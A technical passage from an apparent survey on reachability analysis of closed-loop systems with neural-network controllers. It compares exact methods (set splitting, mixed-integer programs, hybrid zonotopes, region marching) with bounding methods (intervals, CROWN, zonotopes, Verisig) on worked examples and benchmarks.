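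Three patterns are possible at each sample, which gives 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, pattern sequences over 20 periods if the dynamics are ignored. Only 15 of these sequences occur when the loop starts in the initial set [0.5, 1.5].

While x is between 1 and 2, the distance 2 - x grows by a factor of 1.0513 per period, so x falls until it is below 1. From then on, each period multiplies x by 0.9487, so x never returns to 1. Every sequence therefore consists of k periods with both neurons off, followed by 20 - k periods with only the first neuron on. The run from x = 1.5 has k = 14, and the other starting states produce every smaller k down to 0, which makes 15 sequences. The starting values that separate them are 1, 1.049, 1.095 and so on, up to 1.478.

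Another loop with two neurons behaves very differently. Its plant is x' = u, x starts in [0, 1], the control period is again 0.1 s, and the controller is

u = 10 ReLU(x) - 40 ReLU(x - 1/2)

Since x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the sampled map on [0, 1] is

x⁺ = 2 ReLU(x) - 4 ReLU(x - 1/2)

This is the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the right half. Apart from the single point x = 0, only the neuron ReLU(x - 1/2) switches, so the controller uses only two patterns. But after k periods, x is a piecewise linear function of the starting state with 2^k pieces. After 20 periods there are 1,048,576 pieces, each about a millionth wide, and every one of the 2^20 sequences of the two patterns occurs.

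The two loops differ in how many starting states can arrive at a kink. Each such state marks a new boundary between pattern sequences. The map of the running example is increasing, so at most one starting state lands on each of its two kinks in any period, adding at most two boundaries. Over 20 periods, that allows at most 1 + 2 × 20 = 41 sequences, even if x could start anywhere on the line. The tent map sends two states to each point below the peak, so the number of starting states that land on the kink doubles every period.

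Every piece splits again because each half of the interval also stretches to cover all of [0, 1], including the kink. In the running example, the states between -1 and 1 contract instead, and a set that has entered this region never splits again.

In the running example, folding would require a much steeper controller. The formula for x⁺ shows that the map is increasing as long as the slope of u is above about -10.25, and the steepest part of the two-neuron controller has slope -1. A controller steeper than -10.25 would push a larger x so much harder that it ended the period below a smaller one. With several state variables, the plant can also rotate and shear a set, so the slope alone no longer determines whether the set folds.

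### Splitting a set at each undecided neuron

The most direct exact method carries a list of sets and splits a set whenever a neuron is undecided over it. The sets can be polytopes or star sets. A star set consists of a center, some direction vectors and linear inequalities that restrict the coefficients of those vectors. In the running example, one coefficient a is enough to describe the initial set:

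x = 1 + 0.5a, with -1 ≤ a ≤ 1

The first control period then goes as follows.

1. Find the undecided neurons. Only the first neuron is undecided over this set, and its argument 1 - x is now -0.5a.
2. Split the set at the undecided neuron. Where a ≤ 0, the neuron is on and u = -x. Where a ≥ 0, it is off and u = -1.
3. Apply the plant to each piece. The first becomes x⁺ = 0.9487 + 0.4744a, which covers [0.474, 0.949]. The second becomes x⁺ = 0.9487 + 0.5256a, which covers [0.949, 1.474].

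At the next sample, the first piece lies entirely below 1 and needs no split. The second piece contains 1 and splits at a = 0.098, which corresponds to the starting value 1.049. Each of the first fourteen samples adds one set, and after that the list stays at 15 sets. In the tent-map loop, by contrast, the list doubles every period.

In a larger network, the tool goes through the neurons layer by layer and uses linear programming to discard pieces whose inequalities contradict each other, so it never has to track most of the 2^N patterns. The coefficient a still refers to the starting state, so if a piece overlaps the unsafe set, the tool can recover a starting state that leads there. NNV uses star sets for exact analysis when the plant is linear and the controller is piecewise linear, and switches to enclosures for nonlinear plants. The exact sets describe the loop only at the samples, and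 covering the motion between them requires a flowpipe for each piece.

The tool can stop the list from growing in two ways. It can leave a set whole at some undecided neurons and replace each of those ReLUs with a convex enclosure of its graph, or it can wrap several pieces in one convex set. In the running example, wrapping adds no states, because the union of the pieces [0.474, 0.949] and [0.949, 1.474] is an interval. It loses only the link to the starting state. With more state variables, the union of the pieces is usually not convex, and wrapping then adds states that no trajectory reaches.

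### Mixed-integer encodings

Instead of keeping a list of pieces, an analyst can write the whole loop as one system of constraints and let a solver choose between on and off. Suppose the argument z of a neuron is known to lie between l and h, with l < 0 < h. Its output v = ReLU(z) satisfies

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ hδ, v ≤ z - l(1 - δ)

where δ is a binary variable. If δ = 1, the constraints force v = z and z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. If δ = 0, they force v = 0 and z ≤ 0, so it is off. A linear plant contributes one linear equation per state variable and period. Adding the condition that the state is unsafe at some sample gives a mixed-integer linear program, which has a solution exactly when the loop can violate the property.

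The encoding needs one binary variable for each undecided neuron in each period. In the running example, the first neuron is undecided at the first 14 samples and the second is never undecided, so 14 binary variables are enough. They have 2^14 = 16,384 combinations, of which 15 are feasible.

Solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying all the combinations. They first let every δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this relaxed program has no solution, the loop is safe. If it has one, the solver fixes one of the variables to 0 and then to 1 and examines both cases, so it splits only where the relaxation is too loose to decide. The relaxation is tight when l and h are close to the true range, so good bounds on the neurons matter even for an exact method.

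In the running example, the solver never has to branch. The relaxed ReLU agrees with the true one at both ends of its range, and the relaxed map still increases with x, so the largest and smallest values of x in the relaxed program are the true ones. One linear program per sample is therefore enough to prove that x stays below 2. In loops where the worst case lies in the middle of the set, the solver may have to branch on many binary variables, and a controller with 30 undecided neurons at every sample would need 600 of them over 20 periods. An analyst can cap that number by leaving some of the δ continuous permanently, but this can cause false alarms.

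### Hybrid zonotopes

Solving a mixed-integer program settles one query, whereas a hybrid zonotope stores the same constraints as a set that a tool can pass to the next period. An ordinary zonotope is the set of all points reached by starting at a center and adding vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a coefficient between -1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose coefficients can only be -1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy.

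Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* that a set with b binary generators is a union of 2^b simpler convex sets, one for each choice of the binary coefficients (some may be empty). Zhang and Xu (2026) state in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that each undecided ReLU adds one binary generator, four continuous generators and three equations. The description therefore grows linearly with the number of undecided neurons, even when the number of convex sets doubles with each one.

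| Over 20 periods | Two-neuron loop from [0.5, 1.5] | Tent-map loop from [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern sequences if the dynamics are ignored | about 3.5 billion | 1,048,576 |
| Sequences that occur, each a separate set when splitting | 15 | 1,048,576 |
| Binary generators in a hybrid zonotope | 14 | 20 |

Analyzing the set can take much more computation than constructing it. Even checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty requires solving a mixed-integer program. Siefert and colleagues studied a pendulum controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs each. They tracked it for 15 steps of 0.1 s, starting from any angle. Computing each new set took about 5 milliseconds, but plotting the sets took 7,378 s. Bounding them along the coordinate axes, which gives much of the same information, took 34 s.

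The same example includes a nonlinear plant, whose equations contain a sine and a cosine. Siefert and colleagues cover each curve with a chain of straight segments, thickened enough to contain the curve, and each segment needs a binary generator. To avoid a grid over several variables at once, they break each formula into functions of one or two variables. A product such as xy can be broken down further, into functions of one variable:

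xy = ((x + y)^2 - (x - y)^2)/4

After simplification, the controller needed 20 binary generators and the pendulum 45, so more of them came from the plant than from the ReLUs. The result is an enclosure because the segments are thicker than the curves.

One step of the closed loop has 63 binary generators, and each further step adds another 63. To limit the growth, Siefert and colleagues replace the set with a simpler convex one every three steps. In a second pendulum example, with two hidden layers of 25 ReLUs and 20 steps of 0.05 s, the analysis took 312 s for a small initial set and 2,377 s for a large one. More than 96% of the time went into these simplifications, while constructing all the sets took 8 s.

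They compared these results with four tools from the 2022 and 2023 competitions. All four handled the small initial set, and CORA did so in 0.5 s. On the large one, which covers angles from 0 to 1 radian, the enclosures of all four grew too large to be useful, and only the hybrid zonotopes worked. Siefert and colleagues used the tools' settings for the small set in this comparison; they looked for better settings but found none. NNV also succeeded once they cut the large set into 160 parts. Tracking modes helped on this example because the initial set was wide, but it took unnecessary time on the small set.

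Zhang and Xu apply hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks, which carry hidden values from one time step to the next. Each neuron's input then depends on the previous layer and on the neurons' values one step earlier. If a tool bounded these two sets of values separately, it would combine values from different runs. Zhang and Xu represent both with shared coefficients, so they always come from the same starting state.

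Their method also gives the user direct control over the number of binary generators:

1. Compute a range [l, h] for the argument of every neuron at every time step. Exact ranges would take two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so they use CROWN, a fast bounding method. If a range is too wide, a neuron may look undecided when it is not, which adds an unnecessary binary generator but leaves the set exact.
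2. Give each undecided neuron the score -lh/2. This is the area of the triangle that would replace its graph in a convex relaxation.
3. Rank the neurons across all layers and time steps. Those with the highest scores keep their binary generators, up to a limit that the user sets. For the others, the binary coefficient may take any value between -1 and 1.

Raising the limit never makes the computed set larger, and the set is exact once the limit reaches the number of undecided neurons. With the true ranges of the running example, the first neuron's score falls from 0.125 at the first sample to 0.016 at the fourteenth, so a low limit would relax the late samples first. The score is a heuristic because it measures the error at the neuron but not how strongly that error affects later states.

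Zhang and Xu test the method on two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and a sampling time of 0.1 s. A recurrent network with 4 hidden units replaces the carts' equations, and another with 8 units is the controller. The description contains 3, 5, 6 and 9 undecided neurons at the second, third, fourth and fifth time steps, so the exact set at the fifth step has up to 2^9 = 512 pieces. With a limit of two binary generators, the sets are visibly larger but still contain the exact ones.

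Zhang and Xu also use the same description to compute sets backward. Intersecting the final state with an unsafe region gives all starting states that lead into it, and running the loop from one of those states produces a concrete unsafe run. They report no running times, and their test is small, with 12 hidden units over five time steps. A proof obtained this way applies to the trained model of the carts, and the method does not bound the difference between that model and the real carts.

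### Marching from region to region

A different approach is to start at one state and explore outward. Stargalla and colleagues list four algorithms that start in one linear region and move on to its neighbors, among them the one by Vincent and Schwager. The basic cycle is short:

1. Run the network on one input and record its activation pattern.
2. Write down the linear inequality that each neuron contributes, and use linear programming to find the few that actually bound the region.
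3. Cross each of these boundaries. The neuron behind the boundary switches, which gives the pattern of the neighboring region.
4. Repeat with every region not yet visited.

For the two-neuron controller, a search from x = 1.2 starts with both neurons off. Crossing the region's only boundary, at x = 1, turns the first neuron on. The next region has another boundary at x = -1, where the second neuron turns on as well. The search ends there, without checking the contradictory fourth pattern. In deeper networks, several neurons may switch at the same boundary, and the algorithm has to change all of them together.

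The same search works on a loop with a linear plant if the analyst chains the periods into one large network. For 20 periods of the running example, that network has 40 ReLUs, and each of its regions corresponds to one pattern sequence. A search from x = 1.5 first finds the sequence with fourteen saturated periods. Only one of its 40 inequalities gives a boundary inside the initial set, at 1.478. Crossing that boundary leads to the sequence with thirteen saturated periods, and the search reaches all 15 sequences this way. Each region has an affine formula from the starting state to the final state, so the analyst can compute directly which starting states reach a given target.

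Marching doesn't relax any neurons, so an analyst can limit its growth only by restricting the domain or the number of periods. The work is proportional to the number of regions in the domain, with up to one linear program per neuron in each region. If the unicycle controller had all 2.59 billion regions that its hidden layer allows, a program that processed a thousand regions per second would need 30 days to list them for a single control period.

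## Bounding the controller without enumerating its modes

An exact method has to process every region of the controller that the current states touch. A verifier can avoid this by computing a single set that encloses the network's outputs from all those regions. The work then grows polynomially with the number of neurons, however many activation patterns occur, but the set includes some excess, meaning outputs the network cannot produce from those states. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, describes the choice of method as a trade-off between computing time and excess, and points out that the excess compounds in a control loop because the network's outputs influence its next inputs.

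In the running example, let x range over [0.9, 1.1]. The argument of the first neuron, z = 1 - x, then lies in [-0.1, 0.1], so this neuron is undecided. The second neuron is off. The controller outputs -x when x is below 1 and -1 when x is above 1, so the exact range of u is [-1, -0.9].

### Interval propagation

The method that needs the least computation finds a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lower bound combines the lower ends of the inputs that have positive weights with the upper ends of those that have negative weights. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. A ReLU turns the interval [l, h] into [max(0, l), max(0, h)]. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

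For x in [0.9, 1.1], the first neuron's output lies in [0, 0.1] and the second neuron's output is 0, so u lies in [-1, -0.9]. This is the exact range. Over the wider set [-1.5, 1.5] the method does worse. The first output lies in [0, 2.5] and the second in [0, 0.5], which gives

u = [0, 2.5] - [0, 0.5] - 1 = [-1.5, 1.5]

The true range is [-1, 1]. To get u = 1.5, the first output would have to be 2.5, which happens only at x = -1.5, and the second would have to be 0, which happens only for x ≥ -1. The method allows this combination because it bounds two related quantities as if they were independent. This error is called dependency loss, and in a deep network it happens at every layer.

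Even an exact interval for u produces excess once the plant combines it with x, because the link between the two is lost.

### The triangle around an undecided ReLU

A tighter method keeps the relation between a neuron's argument z and its output v. If the neuron is on or off over the whole set, that relation is a straight line and needs no approximation. If it is undecided, with l < 0 < h, the graph of the ReLU has a kink, and the smallest convex set that contains the graph is a triangle:

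v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ h(z - l)/(h - l)

The third inequality is the line through the two ends of the graph. The triangle is tallest at the kink, where the true output is 0 but the line allows

-lh/(h - l)

For the first neuron over [0.9, 1.1], l = -0.1 and h = 0.1, so the largest gap is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05. At x = 1 the true control input is -1, but the triangle allows any value from -1 to -0.95.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used a linear approximation of this kind for the whole network to guide a search over which neurons are on and which are off. Without the search, the approximation is a single linear program. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) calls such a program sound but incomplete. The triangle can also be used in the star sets that exact methods split. According to *Extending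 Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions* (2023), each undecided neuron then adds one variable and three inequalities to the star instead of splitting it.

The triangle is the smallest convex set around a single ReLU, but the bounds can still be too wide when a network has several undecided neurons, because each triangle constrains only one neuron. Over [-1.5, 1.5], the linear program for the two-neuron controller gives a range of about [-1.083, 1.083] for u, which is much closer to the exact range of [-1, 1] than the interval result.

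### Linear bounds propagated backwards

Solving a linear program for every bound on every neuron is slow in a large network. CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, replaces the linear programs with substitution. It keeps only one line above each neuron's graph and one below it. For an undecided ReLU these are

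az ≤ v ≤ h(z - l)/(h - l), with a anywhere between 0 and 1

To find an upper bound on the output, CROWN works from the last layer to the first:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line, and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
3. Insert the formulas for the neurons' arguments. The bound is now a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons.
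4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain.

The lower bound uses the opposite lines. The method first needs l and h for every neuron, which it finds by treating each neuron in turn as the output. The total computation grows as m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

In the running example, u = v - 1 while the second neuron is off. Over [0.9, 1.1] this gives

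a(1 - x) - 1 ≤ u ≤ -0.45 - 0.5x

These bounds are functions of x, so they keep part of the link between u and x that an interval loses. Li and colleagues say this is why backward propagation yields much tighter bounds than intervals do. Its running time is comparable to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

The best slope a depends on the quantity being bounded. With a = 0 the lower bound is u ≥ -1, which is the exact minimum of u. With a = 1 it is u ≥ -x, which falls to -1.1 at the right end of the set, so a = 0 is better for bounding u alone. But the aim is to bound the plant's next state, which is 1.0513x + 0.1025u if the actuator responds instantly. This is smallest at x = 0.9, where u ≥ -x is exact and u ≥ -1 is too low by 0.1. As a result, a = 1 gives the next state's true minimum of 0.854, while a = 0 gives 0.844.

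Zhang and colleagues set a to 1 if h ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses a lower line parallel to the upper one. On image classifiers with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified perturbations 19 to 26% larger with their rule than with Fast-Lin.

Minimizing the area neuron by neuron does not always give the best bound on the output. Over [-1.5, 1.5], the rule yields [-1.5, 1.5] for the two-neuron controller, which is no better than interval propagation. For the upper bound, a slope of 5/6 on the second neuron would make the terms in x cancel:

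u ≤ (5/6)(1.5 - x) - (5/6)(-1 - x) - 1 = 1.083

This matches the linear program. A variant called α-CROWN searches for good slopes, and the competition tool CROWN-Reach uses it alongside the original method.

### Zonotope propagation

Zonotopes move forward through the network, as intervals do, but they record where each uncertainty came from. The set [0.9, 1.1] becomes x = 1 + 0.1a, where a is now a coefficient between -1 and 1. A weighted sum of zonotopes is again a zonotope, without any error. At an undecided ReLU, the method encloses the graph between two parallel lines, both with the slope of the triangle's upper side:

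v = hz/(h - l) + g/2 + (g/2)b, where g = -lh/(h - l) and b lies between -1 and 1

The new coefficient b stands for the unknown position between the lines. In the running example g is 0.05, and

u = -0.975 - 0.05a + 0.025b

The coefficient a appears in both x and u, so when the plant combines them, the shared part adds up correctly. One period later,

x = 0.9513 + 0.1000a + 0.0026b

Only the last term, which comes from the kink, makes the enclosure wider than the true range.

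A zonotope is symmetric about its center, so it cannot represent a triangle. The strip between the parallel lines has twice the triangle's area. Each undecided neuron also adds a generator, and tools must occasionally merge generators, which enlarges the approximation further. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products and powers of the coefficients.

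The following table compares the methods on the running example, assuming that the actuator responds instantly.

| Method | u for x in [0.9, 1.1] | x one period later | u for x in [-1.5, 1.5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [-1, -0.9] | [0.854, 1.054] | [-1, 1] |
| Intervals | [-1, -0.9] | [0.844, 1.064] | [-1.5, 1.5] |
| Triangles with linear programming | [-1, -0.9] | [0.854, 1.054] | [-1.083, 1.083] |
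| CROWN with the minimum-area rule | [-1.1, -0.9] | [0.854, 1.054] | [-1.5, 1.5] |
| Zonotope | [-1.05, -0.9] | [0.849, 1.054] | [-1.417, 1.417] |

Intervals give the exact range of u in the first column but the widest range of x in the second. The method with the tightest bounds on the network alone can therefore give the loosest bounds on the closed loop.

### What a kink costs

The same methods work for smooth activations, but the bounding lines are chosen differently. Where tanh or the sigmoid curves downward over the input interval, CROWN uses the line through the two ends of the graph as the lower bound and a tangent as the upper bound. Where the function curves upward, the two swap roles. If the interval contains the point where the curvature changes sign, both bounds are tangents, and each touches the curve on one side of that point and passes through the end of the graph on the other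 side. For activations whose bounding lines nobody has derived by hand, such as Mish, *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* fits a piecewise-linear approximation, extends it to upper and lower envelopes and derives the lines from those.

As the set shrinks, the gap closes faster for smooth activations than for kinked ones. If the kink lies in the middle of an interval of width w, then l = -w/2 and h = w/2, and the gap is w/4. For a smooth function whose second derivative is at most M in absolute value, two parallel lines at most Mw²/8 apart can enclose the graph. For tanh, M is about 0.77.

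| Width of the argument's range | ReLU, kink in the middle | tanh, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0038 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.000038 |
| 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.00000038 |

Making the range ten times narrower reduces the gap tenfold for ReLU and a hundredfold for tanh. The two formulas give the same value at a width of about 2.6, and for wider ranges the guarantee for tanh is weaker than the one for ReLU.

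The kink also affects only a few pieces when an analyst splits the set, which is an advantage. If the analyst splits [0.9, 1.1] into ten pieces, at most one has the kink in its interior and the ReLU is exactly linear on the others, whereas a tanh neuron has some gap on every piece. A grid with k intervals along each of d state variables has k^d boxes, and a single neuron's hyperplane crosses roughly k^(d-1) of them. The average gap over all boxes therefore also falls with the square of the box width. But a safety proof must succeed on every box, and on a box that contains a kink, the gap falls only in proportion to the width.

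Raising the degree of the approximation does not help much either. The mathematician Sergei Bernstein studied how well a polynomial of degree n can approximate |x| on [-1, 1]. For large n, the smallest possible error is about 0.28/n, and the number 0.28 is known as Bernstein's constant. Since

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2

the error for a ReLU is half as large, about 0.14/n. Halving it requires doubling the degree. An error of one millionth would take a polynomial of degree 140,000.

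For analytic functions, which include the sigmoid and tanh, each additional degree divides the error by a roughly constant factor. For tanh on [-1, 1], this factor is about 3.4, and a polynomial of degree 11 brings the error below one millionth. The difference grows with several inputs, because the number of possible terms then increases quickly with the degree. A general polynomial in four variables has 1,001 terms at degree 10 and about 4.6 million at degree 100.

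This matters for Taylor models, which many tools use to follow the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial, built from a function's derivatives at one point, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error. A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, and moving the expansion point away from the kink does not solve the problem. At z = 0.01, the first derivative is 1 and all higher ones are zero, so the Taylor polynomial is z, whatever the degree. Over [-0.1, 0.1], the error interval has to cover deviations of up to 0.1, which is twice the gap of the triangle.

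This causes no problem within a control period, because u is constant and the plant's own equations are usually smooth, but it does at each sample, when the tool has to pass the state through the network. Tools that use Taylor models for the plant therefore need another way to bound a ReLU controller. CROWN-Reach, for example, computes linear bounds on the network and inserts them into the Taylor models. ReachNN, an older tool, uses Bernstein polynomials, which require only the function's values, not its derivatives.

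Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that, even for a smooth activation, a Taylor series converges only up to the distance of the nearest singularity in the complex plane. The sigmoid is infinite at πi and -πi, so a Taylor expansion of any degree around 0 fails once the input range extends more than about 3.14 to either side. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper shrinks this limit to about 0.314, so a steep enough sigmoid behaves much like a kink.

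Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error over the whole interval, avoid this limit. Xie and Alanwar compare the two types of polynomial on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) over [-1, 1]. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide. In their closed-loop tests, some specifications went from "unknown" to "proven" when only the type of polynomial changed. Their proofs apply to a discrete-time map that approximates the plant with one numerical step per period. A proof about the continuous plant would also need to bound the error of that step and the plant's motion between samples.

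Xie and Alanwar also show that no polynomial zonotope of any degree can exactly match the graph of a sigmoid. For a ReLU network, by contrast, splitting at the undecided neurons gives the exact output set.

### Turning a sigmoid network into a hybrid automaton

Verisig, the conversion of sigmoid networks into hybrid automata by Ivanov and colleagues, avoids approximating the activation function and leaves the bounding to a tool that already handles differential equations. The quadratic equation behind it gives the slope of the sigmoid σ in terms of its own value:

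σ' = σ(1 - σ)

Suppose a neuron has the argument z. Verisig introduces an artificial time t and defines g(t) = σ(tz). By the chain rule,

g' = z g(1 - g), with g(0) = 0.5

At t = 1, g equals σ(z), the neuron's output. If z is between 0.8 and 1.2, all solutions start at 0.5 and end between 0.690 and 0.769. A flowpipe tool can enclose these solutions the same way it encloses a plant's motion. The version for tanh uses tanh' = 1 - tanh².

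A full network with L layers, of which the last is linear, runs through L + 1 modes in a fixed order:

1. The first mode takes no time. On leaving it, the automaton computes the arguments of the first hidden layer and sets every g to 0.5.
2. In each of the next L - 1 modes, one hidden layer's neurons evolve from t = 0 to t = 1. The automaton then uses their final values to compute the next layer's arguments, and resets g and t.
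3. On entering the last mode, the automaton computes the network's output u.

With N neurons per layer, this takes N variables for the values g and N for the arguments, which stay constant within a mode. The plant then moves for one control period with u held fixed, and the cycle repeats.

The conversion is exact, so all overapproximation comes from the flowpipe tool. The number of modes depends only on the number of layers, and their order is fixed, so the network causes no branching. The method does not work for ReLU because the derivative of ReLU(tz) with respect to t is ReLU(z), the quantity the method is supposed to find.

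The drawback of this approach is that it adds variables and integration. A plant with two state variables and a controller with 16 neurons per layer becomes a system with more than 30 variables, and the flowpipe tool has to integrate through every hidden layer in every control period. Ivanov and colleagues used the general-purpose tool Flow* and noted that a specialized tool could exploit the quadratic equations and their monotone solutions.

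The Verisig paper compared its method with mixed-integer programming on networks with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 neurons per layer. The mixed-integer version approximated each sigmoid with about 100 linear pieces to reach similar accuracy. That version was faster for small networks and for larger ones with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth, while Verisig's grew linearly. The comparison covered only the networks, without a plant.

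Their first case study with a closed loop is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car with a weak engine stands in a valley and has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum for the other. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. The aim was to prove that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between -0.6 and -0.4. (The reward is 100 for arriving, minus a penalty for using the engine.)

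Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 intervals, because the controller acts very differently from different positions and one large set produced too much excess. Verification succeeded on twelve intervals, taking 465 to 1,424 s for each and about three hours in total, but failed on [-0.6, -0.59]. They then simulated the run from -0.6 and got a reward of only 88, so the failure came from a real defect in the controller and not from excess.

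The second case study is a quadrotor with six state variables that must stay within 0.32 m of a planned path for 30 control steps. Its controller has two hidden layers of 20 tanh neurons and selects one of eight actions. The starting positions form a square 0.1 m wide, which Ivanov and colleagues divided into 16 smaller squares. They proved the 0.32 m bound for all 16. Each proof took 647 to 3,534 s, for a total of about seven and a half hours.

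They attribute the longer times to the discrete choice of action, not to the larger number of state variables. When a set of states permits more than one action, the tool has to follow each action separately, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Smooth neurons eliminate branching inside the network, but branching returns if the controller's final output is a choice between alternatives.

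### Measured results for ReLU and smooth controllers

For networks in isolation, smooth neurons do not automatically make verification easier, although the approximation results suggest that ReLU controllers should be harder to verify than smooth ones. Zhang and colleagues certified how far every pixel of a handwritten digit can change without changing the classification. For networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified change was 0.026 with ReLU, 0.021 with sigmoid and 0.012 with tanh. On a set of small color photographs, the ReLU network's figure was about twice that of the tanh network. These results do not show that ReLU is easier to bound, because the certified change depends on both how robust each trained network is and how tight the bounds are.

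For control loops, the most direct evidence comes from TORA, the benchmark with a cart on a spring and a rotating weight inside, for which the 2026 competition used three controllers. Its plant is mildly nonlinear:

x1' = x2, x2' = -x1 + 0.1 sin(x3), x3' = x4, x4' = u

Sasaki and colleagues report that three tools proved the required property for all three controllers under the benchmark's sampling scheme.

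| Tool | ReLU controller | Sigmoid controller | "Tanh" controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 s | 4.7 s | 2.4 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 s, in 12 parts | 7.1 s | 5.9 s |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 s, in 240 parts | 0.15 s | 0.12 s |

JuliaReach fits the expectation very well. Its developers found the approximation error for the ReLU controller hard to control and had to divide the initial set into 240 boxes, while the other two controllers needed no division. CROWN-Reach showed the opposite order, running about twice as fast on the ReLU controller as on the others, even though it divided that controller's initial set into 12 parts.

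The controllers also faced different tasks:

| | ReLU controller | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| Property | stay between -2 and 2 in all four variables | reach a goal region |
| Time span | 20 s | 5 s |
| Control period | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| Width of the initial set in each variable | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The initial set for the ReLU controller has about 417 times the volume of the one for the two smooth controllers. After JuliaReach cut it into 240 boxes, each box was still 1.7 times as large as the smooth controllers' entire initial set. Each box also had to pass through 20 control periods instead of 10. JuliaReach needed about 0.014 s per box and control period for the ReLU controller and 0.012 to 0.015 s for the other two, so the large difference in total time comes entirely from the number of boxes and periods. These results don't show whether so many boxes were necessary because of the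 kinks or because of the larger set and longer time span. The networks may also differ in size, since the benchmark description gives 20 neurons per hidden layer for the smooth controllers but no width for the ReLU controller.

The "tanh" controller may not be smooth. In the benchmark description, both of the other controllers have sigmoid hidden layers and a tanh output, but this one is labelled "ReLU/tanh" in the sections on CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach. If that label is right, its hidden layers are ReLUs, and comparing it with the sigmoid controller is much fairer, because the two share the property, the time span, the initial set and the control period. In that comparison, all three tools were faster on the network with ReLU hidden layers.

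## Computing guaranteed bounds for a stiff plant

Once a verifier has bounds on the controller's output, it has to compute bounds on the plant's state over one control period. The comparison of bounding methods treated the actuator in the two-neuron loop as instantaneous, which reduced this calculation to one multiplication and one addition. The real actuator obeys y' = -1000(y - u), and the simplest way of computing guaranteed bounds for it needs more than 100 time steps per control period.

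### One validated integration step

A validated solver returns sets that are guaranteed to contain the exact solution, whereas an ordinary numerical solver returns only an approximation. *Validated Explicit and Implicit Runge-Kutta Methods* (Alexandre dit Sandretto and Chapoutot, 2016) describes a solver that computes each step in two phases. It first finds a rough enclosure that contains the whole motion during the step, then uses it to compute a much tighter enclosure of the state at the end of the step.

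In the run of the two-neuron loop that starts at x = 1.5, the actuator starts at y = 0, the held input is u = -1, and the step length h is 0.0005 s.

1. Find a rough enclosure. The solver guesses an interval, here [-1, 0]. As long as y stays in it, the slope -1000(y + 1) lies between -1000 and 0, so y can fall by at most 0.0005 × 1000 = 0.5 during the step. The resulting interval, [-0.5, 0], lies inside the guess. This check is the Picard test, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that if it succeeds, a unique solution exists and stays in the guessed interval. The smaller interval [-0.5, 0] is then a valid rough enclosure too.
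2. Expand the solution. The simplest expansion is Euler's method, which follows the initial slope: 0 - 0.0005 × 1000 = -0.5.
3. Bound the remainder. By Taylor's theorem, the error of Euler's method is h²/2 times the second derivative of y at some unknown moment during the step. That derivative is 1,000,000(y + 1), which lies between 500,000 and 1,000,000 over the rough enclosure. The remainder is therefore between 0.0625 and 0.125.
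4. Add the two and re-cover the result. After 0.0005 s, y lies in [-0.4375, -0.375]. (The exact value is about -0.393.) With several state variables, the solver now has to cover the result with a set of a type it can store, such as a box, before it takes the next step.

Practical solvers use longer expansions and round every number outward, so that floating-point errors cannot invalidate the bounds.

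If the Picard test fails, the solver tries a larger guess or a shorter step. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem*, point out that nobody has proved that existing validated solvers always finish. They present an algorithm that they prove always finishes, as long as a solution exists for every starting state. To reach the required accuracy, the algorithm may have to shrink the set of starting states.

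### Stiffness and the length of the step

With a step of 0.002 s, the same test fails. The guess [-1, 0] produces [-2, 0], which doesn't fit inside it. If the solver takes [-2, 0] as its next guess, the slope ranges from -1000 to 1000, and the test produces [-2, 2]. The guess after that produces [-6, 2]. The width doubles every time, so no guess succeeds.

For a step of h seconds, the test multiplies the width of the guess by 1000h and adds the width of the starting interval. The result can fit inside the guess only if 1000h is less than 1, so the step must be shorter than 0.001 s. Each control period therefore needs more than 100 steps, and the 2 s covered by the requirement need more than 2,000. Zhang and Yap give the general condition as h < 1/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how steeply the rate of change depends on the state.

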